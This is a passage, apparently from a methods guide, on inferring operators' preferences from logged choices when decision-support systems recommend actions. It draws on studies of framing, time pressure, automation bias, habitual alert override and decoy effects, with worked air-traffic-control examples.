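Goldin and Reck also have a method for learning about preferences without deciding which of these models is right. It requires two actions and two groups of people. In our version, the system recommends the climb to one group of controllers and the turn to the other, and each controller chooses once. The method relies on four assumptions:

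- *Frame separability:* the recommendation doesn't change which action a controller prefers.
- *Frame exogeneity:* the controllers who see one recommendation are no different from those who see the other.
- *The consistency principle:* controllers who would choose the same action under either recommendation do prefer that action.
- *Frame monotonicity:* recommending an action never makes anyone switch away from it.

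Suppose 65% of controllers choose the climb when the system recommends it, and 40% choose it when the system recommends the turn. That 40% choose the climb against the recommendation, so they would also choose it with the recommendation. In the group that is recommended the climb, 35% choose the turn anyway, so they would choose it either way. Since the two groups are alike, we can add these percentages. So 75% of controllers would make the same choice under either recommendation, and 40/75, or 53%, of them prefer the climb.

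The other 25% choose whatever the system recommends, so we can't tell from these data what they prefer. Between 40% and 65% of all controllers prefer the climb, depending on how many of this 25% do.

The followers may not have the same preferences as everyone else. Goldin and Reck applied their method to a firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 49% when employees had to opt in and 86% when they had to opt out. This implies that 63% of employees would make the same choice under either system, and 78% of those preferred to enrol.

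For the remaining employees, the estimated share who preferred to enrol depends on the model. Goldin and Reck estimated 71% when they assumed that these employees had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, and 56% when they assumed that these employees kept the default because they had little at stake. Better-paid employees were both more consistent and more likely to prefer enrolment, so it would have been a mistake to treat the remaining employees as if they were like the consistent ones.

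### Using haste to learn about the followers

Goldin and Reck suggest another way to learn about people who follow the frame, which is to find something that changes how susceptible people are to the frame without changing what they prefer. They call this a *decision quality instrument* and give time pressure as one example.

Suppose we also randomly assign some controllers to choose without a tight deadline. Their figures are 55% and 45%.

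| | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the climb when the system recommends it | 65% | 55% |
| Choose the climb when the system recommends the turn | 40% | 45% |
| Always choose the climb | 40% | 45% |
| Always choose the turn | 35% | 45% |
| Follow the recommendation | 25% | 10% |

Time pressure made 15% of the controllers follow whichever recommendation they received. Without it, a third of this group (5% of all controllers) would always have chosen the climb, and the rest (10% of all controllers) would always have chosen the turn. The climb is therefore less popular in this group than among the controllers who stayed consistent under pressure, 53% of whom prefer it.

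If the 10% of controllers who follow the recommendation even without a deadline resemble those who follow it only in a hurry, about 48% of all controllers prefer the climb. From the hurried choices alone, we might have guessed that a small majority did.

The estimate needs a lot of data because it depends on small differences between groups. With 500 controllers in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate of a third would run from about 3% to 64%.

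Haste must also have no effect on choices except to make people more susceptible to the recommendation. Goldin and Reck note that we can check this by comparing hurried and unhurried choices with no frame present, where haste should make no difference. But in Kocher and colleagues' experiment, haste made students choose sure losses more often, even though they had no recommendation to follow. An analyst should therefore test whether the deadline changes choices from menus with no recommendation before using it as an instrument.

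### Why the result is not one operator's values

These percentages describe a group of controllers facing one conflict. Each controller chose only once, so we can't tell who was consistent. A controller who accepted a recommendation to climb might have wanted to climb anyway.

An analyst could instead apply the method to one controller's choices across many similar cases. The result would then be the share of cases in which the controller prefers the climb. That share depends on the cases as well as on the controller, because a controller with fixed values will prefer the climb more often if more of the aircraft are light.

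The analyst can learn more about values by varying the trade-off. Goldin and Reck show that their method can recover what demand would be without the frame if choices are observed at different prices. For controllers, the delay from turning could take the place of price. Suppose that, after correcting for the recommendation, 65% of consistent controllers prefer the turn when it adds two minutes, but only 45% do when it adds three. The longest delay the median consistent controller would accept to avoid the risk of a failed climb is then between two and three minutes. Such estimates describe the distribution of values in the group, but not where any particular controller falls in it.

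### What happens to the assumptions when the frame is advice

The first assumption is the hardest to defend, because a recommendation is meant to change which action the operator thinks is better. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that employees might read a default as advice from their employer. They think this unlikely in the pension data, partly because employees who were not automatically enrolled did not move their contributions to the default rate. No comparable defence exists for a system that openly gives advice.

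In the example with the warning scores and no deviation cost, the controller climbs in 62.5% of cases when the system recommends the climb and in 12.5% when it recommends the turn. From this difference, Goldin and Reck's method would wrongly imply that the recommendation alone determines the choice in half of all cases. The controller in fact updates correctly and has the same values throughout.

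One solution is to show the system's estimate of the risk in every case and vary only the recommendation mark. If the operator understands that the mark is based entirely on that estimate, the mark adds no information, and any remaining effect must come from the drawbacks of deviating from the recommendation or the effort saved by following it.

Exogeneity fails in ordinary logs because a good system recommends the climb when the climb is better. Controllers would choose it more often in those cases even if they never looked at the recommendation. The analyst could compare only cases with the same recorded features, but this doesn't help if the system or the controller used information missing from the log. Randomising the recommendation in a simulator solves the problem, although controllers may stop trusting the system if it often gives bad advice. The analyst could reduce that risk by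 randomising only when the system rates the two actions almost equally.

The consistency principle can fail even if the recommendation has no effect. A controller might always choose the turn because it comes first on the screen. Goldin and Reck's method would count that choice as a preference for the turn, because it removes only the bias caused by what the analyst varied.

Some operators may defy the system, rejecting an action *because* it is recommended, which violates monotonicity. In one study, controllers rejected their own earlier solutions when a system presented them as advice. Suppose 10% of controllers always do the opposite of what the system recommends. The original figures of 65% and 40% then mean that 30% always choose the climb, 25% always choose the turn and 35% follow the recommendation. Consistent controllers therefore make up 55% of the total, instead of the 75% calculated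 under monotonicity, and the share of them who prefer the climb is 55% instead of 53%.

The second error is small because defiers add equally to both sides, which only pulls the estimate towards 50%. Goldin and Reck prove that the estimate always errs in this direction, so at least 53% of consistent controllers prefer the climb. But unless we can rule out defiance, we know only that between 5% and 100% of all controllers prefer it. A majority could even choose one option under each frame while a majority prefers the other.

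### Advice under time pressure in experiments

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it. Rosbach and colleagues report that some earlier studies found that people depended more on automation under time pressure, while others found that they depended on it less.

Their own experiment involved 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from an AI system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

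Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias when an expert started on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for DNA sequencing, but followed the AI to the wrong side. They measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its prediction).

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
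| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The countdown significantly increased reliance (p = 0.017) but did not increase the number of overturned judgements. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because the errors were larger under time pressure. That conclusion is weak, because with 19 cases on each side, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6, and they report it only descriptively.

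The increase in reliance may well have been rational. The countdown made the experts' unaided estimates about 13% less accurate but didn't affect the AI. If the experts' errors and the AI's errors are independent and average out to zero, the best weight on each estimate is inversely proportional to its squared error. If 0.48 was the right weight on the AI without the countdown, the right weight with it is 0.54, which is what the experts used. The exact match is partly luck, but the calculation shows that greater reliance under time pressure need not be a bias.

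The 7% rate of overturned judgements is also hard to interpret. Its denominator includes cases where the expert was initially wrong or the AI was right, so the rate would be higher among cases where wrong advice could do harm. But the experts might have changed some of these judgements anyway, since people often give different answers when they repeat a difficult visual task. No group repeated the task without the AI.

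If people treat advice as evidence and have some information of their own, they should follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If advice acts as pressure, it could increase acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by written explanations. Reliance differed between the types of explanation, but accuracy did not. The additional reliance came largely from cases where the prediction was wrong, so the explanations seem to have acted more as pressure than as evidence.

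People also took much longer to respond to the most persuasive explanations, even though the clock started only after the whole explanation was on the screen. A slow response therefore doesn't show that someone resisted the advice.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, test the effect of haste more directly. Members of the public solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to sick aliens. In the larger experiment, the researchers assigned 316 people to work either with or without time pressure. Some saw the AI's recommendation before choosing, and others saw it only after giving an initial answer. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first accepted wrong advice more often and answered faster than those in the other conditions. Swaroop and colleagues did not find this pattern among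 people working without time pressure.

In a smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. The timer changed their behaviour, and the change persisted after it was removed. This is a problem for anyone who uses time pressure to vary decision quality, because an operator's unhurried choices may still reflect an earlier deadline. It would be safer to assign different operators to the two conditions, or at least to test each operator without a deadline first.

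People who often accepted wrong advice in the first half of the experiments also tended to do so in the second. An analyst who estimated a single effect of the recommendation for all operators would therefore correct too much for some people and too little for others.

The effect of haste also depends on when the advice appears. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier studies. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to abandon it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues showed people a recommendation after they had made an initial decision, and those with less time were less likely to accept it. In both cases, people in a hurry tended to stay with whatever came first. Haste can therefore make operators *less* likely to accept a late recommendation, which would reverse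 the calculation based on the decision quality instrument.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested late recommendations on 35 trauma clinicians. The clinicians watched 12 simulated cases and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Each case included a spoken report of about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had to decide no later than 30 seconds after it ended. They had no AI support in three cases. In another three, an AI display summarised the patient's information, and in the remaining six it also gave recommendations once the report had ended. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

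The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Information alone had no significant effect, and adding recommendations to it had no significant further effect, so we can't tell how much the recommendations contributed. Every condition had a time limit, so we also can't tell how time pressure affected the decisions.

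A clinician's final answer can agree with a recommendation without being caused by it. In 134 of the 408 decisions that were due to come with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. In another 166, the clinician saw the recommendation and gave a final answer that agreed with it, but in 114 of those, the clinician had chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. Someone reading a log of final answers would count all 166 as acceptances, although the recommendation could have caused at most 52 of them.

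The clinicians switched in 15 of 66 cases when a correct recommendation contradicted an answer they had already given, but in only 2 of 31 cases when a wrong one did. These numbers are small, but the difference suggests that the clinicians used the advice as evidence instead of simply giving in to it. To make this comparison for working operators, an analyst would need a choice record that also includes when the recommendation appeared and when the operator first selected an action.

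## Habitual acceptance and habitual override

An operator who has accepted a system's advice hundreds of times may start to accept it without considering what the action will achieve. A *habit* is a response that a cue triggers automatically, whatever the person's current goal, so it persists, at least for a while, after its outcome has lost its value. For an operator, the cue might be the recommendation mark or a pop-up alert, and the response might be clicking "accept" or "dismiss".

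In a log, a habit can look the same as a stable preference or a sensible rule of thumb. Suppose a controller always accepts when the system recommends turning the northbound aircraft. The controller may prefer the turn for its short delay, or may follow a rule such as "accept unless there is a storm nearby" because checking every case would take too long. Then some airspace closes, and any aircraft that turns has to circle for fifteen minutes. A controller who knows about the closure will stop accepting the turn if the earlier choices came from that preference or rule, but will sometimes still click "accept" if they came from habit.

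### The devaluation test

Psychologists test for habits by making an outcome worthless and checking whether people still act to get it. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained 29 people for six days on a game with four organisations. Players learned whether to phone each organisation or cycle to it. Correct responses earned points and a picture, which showed faces for two organisations and landscapes for the other two.

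After 1,440 training trials, the researchers told players that their character was now bored with one kind of picture, and that they would lose points by responding to the organisations that led to it. The test showed the same organisations, but with a question mark in place of the picture so that players could not learn from the results. If a player still made the old response for the unwanted picture, the researchers counted it as a habitual slip.

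A version for controllers would change what the turn achieves and leave the display alone:

1. Controllers resolve many simulated conflicts in which the recommended turn costs two minutes.
2. The experimenter tells them that turned aircraft in one sector must now circle for fifteen minutes, and that the system doesn't know this. The system goes on recommending the turn.
3. The experimenter asks each controller what the turn now costs in each sector, and whether it is still worth choosing.
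4. Controllers resolve more conflicts in both sectors without seeing the results.
5. The analyst compares how often they accept the turn in the two sectors.

If controllers accept the recommendation 90% of the time in the unaffected sector and 10% of the time in the affected one, they are mostly choosing it for what it achieves. If the figures are 90% and 60%, much of their acceptance has little to do with the delay. Controllers need to know that the system doesn't account for the closure, because otherwise they might reasonably assume that it does.

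The questions in step 3 matter because a failed devaluation can look like a habit. Rafei's players gave the correct picture in 93% of questions on the first day but only 79% just before the test. Two players did the opposite of what the new instructions required, so they may have misunderstood them. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) warns that an inadequate devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

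### When habits surface

Researchers long struggled to demonstrate habits in human volunteers, who adapted easily when a task changed. Hardwick and colleagues suspected that people were preparing the habitual response but replacing it before they acted (*Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, 2019).

Researchers taught 22 people to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols. In one condition, people practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and in the other they practised only until they knew the pairs. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people needed about 40 trials to learn the new pairs in both conditions, as if the extra practice had left no habit.

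Next, people heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at varying times, leaving them between 0 and 1.2 seconds to prepare. People guessed when they had less than about 0.3 seconds. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key. The extra practice raised the share of these errors by 25 percentage points in the first 0.3 seconds after an accurate response became possible, and by 7 points in the next 0.3 seconds.

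Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race between two responses. Suppose the old response is ready after 0.4 seconds and the correct one replaces it after 0.6. Someone who has to act at 0.5 seconds will press the old key, while someone who acts at 0.8 will press the correct one. The habit is present in both cases, but it affects the choice only in the first.

Another 14 people practised for 20 days. They made more habitual errors at short delays than people who had practised for four days. In the model, this is mainly because the old response was ready sooner. They also made more of these errors when there was no deadline, apparently because they kept responding as fast as they had in training.

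A controller with twenty seconds has plenty of time to replace a habitual response, and choosing between two flight paths is very different from pressing a key for a symbol. But the result without a deadline suggests that the time a person takes matters more than the time allowed. So an analyst could flag very fast choices as possibly habitual, although operators may also choose quickly because one action is clearly better.

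How researchers measure a habit also affects how much it seems to depend on haste. Rafei and colleagues gave a second group of 28 people the same training, then reversed the responses for two organisations. They compared the two groups on a habit index, which adjusts the rate of slips for how people responded to the unchanged organisations. The index fell by 0.41 between the shortest and longest preparation times in the reversal test, but by only 0.06 in the devaluation test. Without that adjustment, slips in the devaluation test rose slightly with more time, largely because two players did the opposite of what they were instructed to do. The difference between the tests may arise because the devaluation test required people to withhold a response, and some withheld responses of both kinds when they were short of time. A controller has to choose something, so the version for controllers should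 always include a good alternative to the turn. It should also include controllers with little practice, which Rafei's study lacked, to show how many errors come from haste alone.

### Whether one acceptance leads to the next

Analysts who have only a log can't run a devaluation test. They may notice that operators who accepted the last recommendation are more likely to accept the next one, but this does not show that acceptance is habit-forming. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations:

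- *True state dependence:* making a choice changes the person's preferences or circumstances in a way that affects later choices. An otherwise identical person who had not made it would behave differently.
- *Spurious state dependence:* people differ in lasting ways that the analyst can't see. Past choices predict later ones only because they indicate what kind of person is choosing.

Heckman illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls. In our version, 1,200 controllers each handle two similar cases, and a controller who draws a red ball accepts the recommendation.

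With settled preferences, half the controllers have urns that are 80% red and half have urns that are 40% red. The contents never change. With self-reinforcing acceptance, every controller starts with one red ball and one black ball, puts back each ball they draw, and adds another red one whenever they accept. The expected numbers are as follows.

| First case, then second case | Settled preferences | Self-reinforcing acceptance |
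|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept | 480 | 400 |
| Accept, override | 240 | 200 |
| Override, accept | 240 | 300 |
| Override, override | 240 | 300 |
| Share accepting after an acceptance | 67% | 67% |
| Share accepting after an override | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows are identical, so an analyst who looked only at how often one acceptance follows another could not tell the explanations apart. The order of the choices distinguishes them. With settled preferences, "accept, override" is as common as "override, accept". With self-reinforcing acceptance, "override, accept" is more common, because a controller who has just accepted is less likely to override next.

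But this test misses some habits. If controllers also add a black ball whenever they override, the two mixed orders are again equally common, with 200 controllers in each, even though every choice makes the same choice more likely next time. The same is true of longer sequences.

A difference between the orders doesn't prove that a habit exists either. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) generalises the test to longer histories, and warns that failing the test could also result from preferences that change over time or from temporary influences lasting several choices. Heckman represents this with another urn, whose contents change at random regardless of what the person draws. For a controller, a week of storms could make the recommended turn the best action in case after case.

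Heckman separates the explanations using each person's history of choices. The analyst estimates how each choice depends on earlier ones, with a separate baseline for every person. Without those baselines, lasting differences between people look like effects of their past choices. In his study of married women's employment, methods that handled these differences poorly greatly overstated the effect of past work on later employment. With better methods, an effect still remained for women past their childbearing years.

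The histories also have to be long enough to estimate each person's baseline, or the analyst needs a method that avoids estimating it. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) works out the minimum number of periods for one family of such methods. Ideally, the log should start when an operator first uses the system, because a later log would omit the choices that formed the habit.

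Even true state dependence can come from ordinary learning rather than habit. A controller may accept more advice because earlier advice worked well. An analyst who found that past acceptances affect later ones would still need something like the devaluation test to determine whether learning or habit explains the effect.

### Drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have some of the largest logs of repeated responses to advice. Their ordering systems display an alert when a prescription could interact dangerously with another drug or cause an allergic reaction. The doctor can change the order or override the alert and continue. (Alerts designed to serve a sponsor are a separate problem.)

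Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reviewed 16 studies and estimated an override rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint covering 44 studies, put the rate at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

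*Alert fatigue* is the usual explanation for habitual override, but researchers use the term in different ways. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes overload, where clinicians get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, from desensitisation, where they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. Only desensitisation resembles a habit that grows with practice.

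A study of 112 primary care clinicians in New York covered about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Drug alerts showed similar patterns, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for a decline.

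These results fit overload better than desensitisation. When Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from their launch, acceptance did not steadily fall. They cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation may depend on the alert. The figures for repeats also come from comparing different clinicians, and those who receive many repeats may differ in other ways.

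In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) had better data for detecting a habit. They followed 1,152 physicians in Singapore from the launch of a new alert, which asked whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Physicians dismissed 91% of the 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 73% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

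The researchers gave each physician a habit score H, which starts at zero and changes after each alert:

new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

The variable a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise. α sets how fast the score changes. With α at 0.05, ten dismissals in a row raise the score to 0.40. Physicians with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert and to do so quickly, even with a separate baseline for each physician.

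But the score is only a weighted record of past dismissals, so it can't show that a dismissal was automatic. The alert reappeared whenever a physician opened the patient's record, until someone acted on it. A physician who had already decided that a patient needed the catheter could, with good reason, dismiss every later alert in a second. Wang and colleagues controlled for the number of alerts each physician had received about each patient, but not for decisions the physician had already made. They don't claim that habit caused the dismissals.

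### Why responses to alerts don't measure concern for safety

Doctors often override an alert and deal with the risk in another way, so even a 90% override rate doesn't show that they care little about safety. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), and the next was that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Some doctors may have clicked whichever reason was quickest, but those who gave these reasons sincerely were taking precautions.

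Many alerts also warn of harms that are unlikely for the particular patient. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an interaction will cause harm, and overrides the alert after weighing the risk. By the threshold rule, the doctor treats the harm as at most 999 times as bad as needlessly withholding the drug, which is consistent with caring a great deal about safety. If the doctor dismissed the alert without reading it, we can't infer even that limit.

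Having reviewers judge whether overrides were appropriate doesn't solve the problem. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies in which the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29% to 100%. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covered primary care practices from 2009 to 2011, clinicians accepted 40% of drug-interaction alerts. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and considered 68% appropriate.

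If overriding is right for 68% of alerts, a clinician who dismisses all of them unread will be right 68% of the time, so the figure alone doesn't show good judgement. The analyst also needs to review the alerts clinicians accepted, to see whether they override more often when overriding is right.

Acceptances are no easier to interpret, because they depend heavily on the type of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital system with three levels of alert. The system intercepted 97% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The alerts at each level covered different problems, so doctors may have been responding to the danger, to the label or to how hard it was to proceed with the prescription. An analyst who ignored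 the levels could mistake the effects of a hospital's alert settings for its doctors' values.

### When routine preserves an earlier judgement

Some habits may still reflect what the operator values. A controller who has carefully compared the climb with the turn in many similar cases may no longer need to compare them, much as experienced fire commanders recognise a familiar situation and know what to do. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) found that goals don't determine whether a habitual response is activated, but that people can perform the response while pursuing a goal. They reject the idea that behaviour must be either entirely goal-directed or unaffected by goals.

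Theories of learning suggest how a routine could store a judgement. Kool and colleagues (2018), in a chapter of *Goal-Directed Decision Making*, contrast looking up a stored value for an action with working out its value from a model of what the action will cause. Looking it up is faster, but a stored value can become outdated when circumstances change. The slower method can account for the change immediately.

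How well a stored value reflects what the operator cares about depends on how the operator learned it. A controller sees within minutes whether a turn resolved a conflict and how much delay it caused. A doctor who dismisses an alert immediately saves a few seconds, but harm to the patient is rare and may appear days later, when someone else is on duty. The controller's routine could therefore reflect a reasonable balance of delay and risk, while the doctor's might mainly reflect the time saved.

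Judgement behind a routine can be looked for by checking whether the routine varies with relevant facts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 alerts about painkillers that some patients break down slowly for genetic reasons. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and 4% of the alerts for other patients, so they were not blindly dismissing every alert. They may have reasoned that the previous users had tolerated the drug, though some may have been renewing old prescriptions out of routine.

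An analyst can reasonably infer an operator's values from routine choices if the operator originally weighed the actions, learned from the outcomes that matter in the role, and now faces similar cases. The analyst can check the first condition in the operator's early choices, which should be slower and respond to differences in delay and risk if the operator was weighing the actions. Early choices may be noisier because the operator was still learning the task, but they are more likely than later ones to show the operator trading off delay and risk.

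Once a choice becomes habitual, each repetition adds much less information than an independent judgement would. If a controller settled on a policy of accepting recommendations in five cases and repeated it in 95 more, the log contains 100 choices but perhaps only five independent judgements. An analyst who treated all 100 as independent would report a margin of error about 4.5 times too small. If the controller then overrides a recommended turn because it would delay an air ambulance, that override may reveal more about how they weigh delay against risk than most of the earlier acceptances.

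## Menus arranged to steer the operator

The designer of a decision-support display decides which actions it lists, in what order, with what evidence and for how long. The designer can use any of these decisions to steer operators toward a particular action, and the log will still look like a series of free choices. The designer might be a vendor with a paying sponsor, or a manager who cares more about delay than the controllers do. A program that fills the list automatically can also produce the same arrangements by accident.

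Most of the examples below use two actions, which the display scores for delay in minutes and risk in points:

- The turn has a delay of 6 and a risk of 2.
- The climb has a delay of 2 and a risk of 4.

As before, w is the number of minutes a controller would accept to reduce the risk by one point. The turn takes four extra minutes and avoids two points of risk, so the actions tie when w is 2. An analyst who sees a controller choose the turn will infer that w is at least 2.

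### Leaving an action out

Suppose a controller counts each unit of risk as 2.5 minutes of delay, and a smaller turn is possible, with a delay of 3 minutes and a risk of 3. The total is 10.5 minutes for the small turn, 11 for the turn and 12 for the climb. The controller would choose the small turn, but the designer has left it off the list, so the controller chooses the turn.

An analyst who compares the turn only with the climb correctly infers that w is at least 2. But one who works out the possible actions from the traffic will think the controller also rejected the small turn, and will wrongly infer that w is at least 3. This mistake is like counting an unread line as a rejected one, except that an eye tracker can't reveal it.

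Even a careful analyst learns less from the shortened list than from the full one. If the controller could have chosen the small turn and did, the analyst would know that w was between 1 and 3. Without that option, the choice sets no upper limit on w, and a designer who lists only precautions that cause long delays can make controllers seem willing to accept any delay for safety. If operators can enter their own actions and often enter small turns, that would suggest the list is incomplete.

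### Adding a decoy

A *decoy* is an option that few people choose but that makes another option more popular. Suppose the designer adds a late turn with a delay of 8 and a risk of 2. It is clearly worse than the ordinary turn, because it takes longer and is no safer, but not clearly worse than the climb, because it is less risky. Researchers call the ordinary turn the target and the climb the competitor, and they call the shift in choices towards the target the *attraction effect*. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported it in 1982.

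Another kind of decoy is an extreme option, such as a wide turn with a delay of 10 and no risk, that makes the target the middle choice. The resulting shift toward the target is called the *compromise effect*.

A controller who picks the turn over the climb when the late turn is also on the list, but picks the climb when the late turn is left off, violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. If the designer always includes the late turn, the log never contains the menu without it, so the controller's choices look consistent.

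*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the effect depends on the display. Of the 2,293 participants, almost 2,000 chose among three consumer products, one of them a decoy. The researchers varied the order of the products, the layout, and whether the display used numbers or bar graphs. They found a statistically significant attraction effect in 23 of the 24 combinations, and in many of them people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor.

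That ratio gives the target 60% of the choices between the two. Suppose controllers who are indifferent between the turn and the climb respond the same way, and an analyst fits the logit model with k at 0.2 per minute. A 60% share then implies the turn is better by two minutes, so the analyst estimates w at 3 when it is really 2. If the designer puts the decoy next to the climb instead, the estimate falls to 1.

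Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends beyond tables of numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that it typically disappears when people taste a drink, or when a photo shows even one of the attributes. Hasan and colleagues found that it was weaker with graphs than with numbers, but still present. Decoys seem to work best in numeric tables, which is a problem for studying operators who choose from tables of delays and risk scores.

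### Decoys under time pressure

Theories disagree about whether time pressure weakens the attraction effect. If people notice that one option beats another and use this as a shortcut, decoys should work at least as well when people are rushed. In other models, people compare the options one attribute at a time and gradually build up a preference for the target, so a short deadline should weaken the effect.

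Pettibone (2012), in *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys*, showed 164 students sets of three products for 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds. The figures then disappeared and the students had to choose as fast as possible. When the set included a decoy clearly inferior to the target, they chose the target 56% of the time and the competitor 31%. This gap was significant at 4, 6 and 8 seconds but not at 2, and it grew by about 5 percentage points per second. The compromise effect was smaller, at 39% against 31%, and significant only at 6 and 8 seconds.

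Pettibone concludes that decoys need time to work, but the students may have guessed more often when they had only two seconds. They chose the inferior decoy 19% of the time after two seconds and 6% after eight. If those choices were guesses, and guesses fall equally on all three products, about 57% of all choices were guesses at two seconds and 18% at eight. The extra guessing alone would roughly halve the gap between target and competitor, even if the decoy worked just as well on everyone who wasn't guessing.

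Pettibone replies that most students avoided the decoy even after two seconds, and that they took longer to respond than the eight-second group, which would be unexpected if they were clicking at random. When he subtracted an estimate of the guesses, the target's advantage still grew with time. This is only a rough check, because he had to drop the students for whom the subtraction left nothing.

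In the first experiment of *Fast, Then Slow* (Gaudeul and Crosetto, 2023), 111 people in Grenoble had 20 seconds to find the cheapest petrol among offers that gave a quantity and a total price but no price per litre. They could switch offers at any time, and their pay depended on the offer they had selected at a random second.

The target's lead over the competitor rose to about 25 percentage points within the first few seconds, then fell almost to zero by the end, mostly because people revised their choices. *Fast then Slow* (Gaudeul and Crosetto, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 36% of those who first selected the target chose the competitor next when a decoy was present, compared with 27% without one. In a second experiment with 198 people, about a third of the peak effect remained.

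The early peak may be partly due to the payment rule. Anyone who hadn't yet selected an offer risked getting the decoy at random, so participants had reason to quickly click an offer that was clearly better than the decoy. Operators have no such reason to register a provisional choice. The later decline, however, shows that people can overcome the effect when they have time, a reason to do so and an objectively best answer. The effect persisted when the target and competitor cost the same per litre.

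Together, the experiments suggest that a decoy has little effect in the first second or two and its strongest effect several seconds later, and that the effect may then fade if one action is really better. The time scale for controllers is uncertain, since judging a flight path probably takes longer than judging a price. Still, a deadline that leaves time for one quick comparison but not for reconsidering it could be worse than either a very short deadline or a long one.

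Decoys are easy to find in a log that records the menu. The analyst can search for actions that are worse than exactly one other listed action, and check whether operators choose that other action more often than its scores would predict. Accidental decoys are likely wherever a system lists its top-ranked action together with a slightly worse variant.

### Changing the order, the evidence or the deadline

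A controller who finds both the turn and the climb acceptable, and takes the first acceptable action, will always choose the turn if the designer always lists it first. An analyst would then wrongly infer that the controller strongly prefers the turn.

Rubinstein and Salant describe a broader class of people for whom order matters only in this limited way. Their choices satisfy *partition independence*, which means that splitting a list into parts, choosing from each part and then choosing among the selected options gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. Such a person ranks the options, possibly with ties, and settles each tie by taking either the first or the last of the tied options. An analyst can therefore identify the options that tie for best by showing the same list in different orders, because each of them will be chosen under some order.

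Order can do more than settle ties if it affects which options people compare. Hasan and colleagues found that the attraction effect was strongest when the decoy came first, then the target, then the competitor, and weakest when the competitor came between the decoy and the target.

A designer can also leave the list unchanged and select which evidence to show. The controller in the threshold example treats a failed climb as three times as bad as a needless turn and accepts a probability of failure up to 0.25. The controller initially puts that probability at 0.2. The system has two independent readings of the aircraft's weight, one "heavy" and one "light". Each reading comes out heavy 60% of the time for aircraft that would climb slowly and 30% of the time for the others.

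| Evidence on the display | Probability of a slow climb | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both readings | 0.22 | Climb |
| Heavy reading only | 0.33 | Turn |

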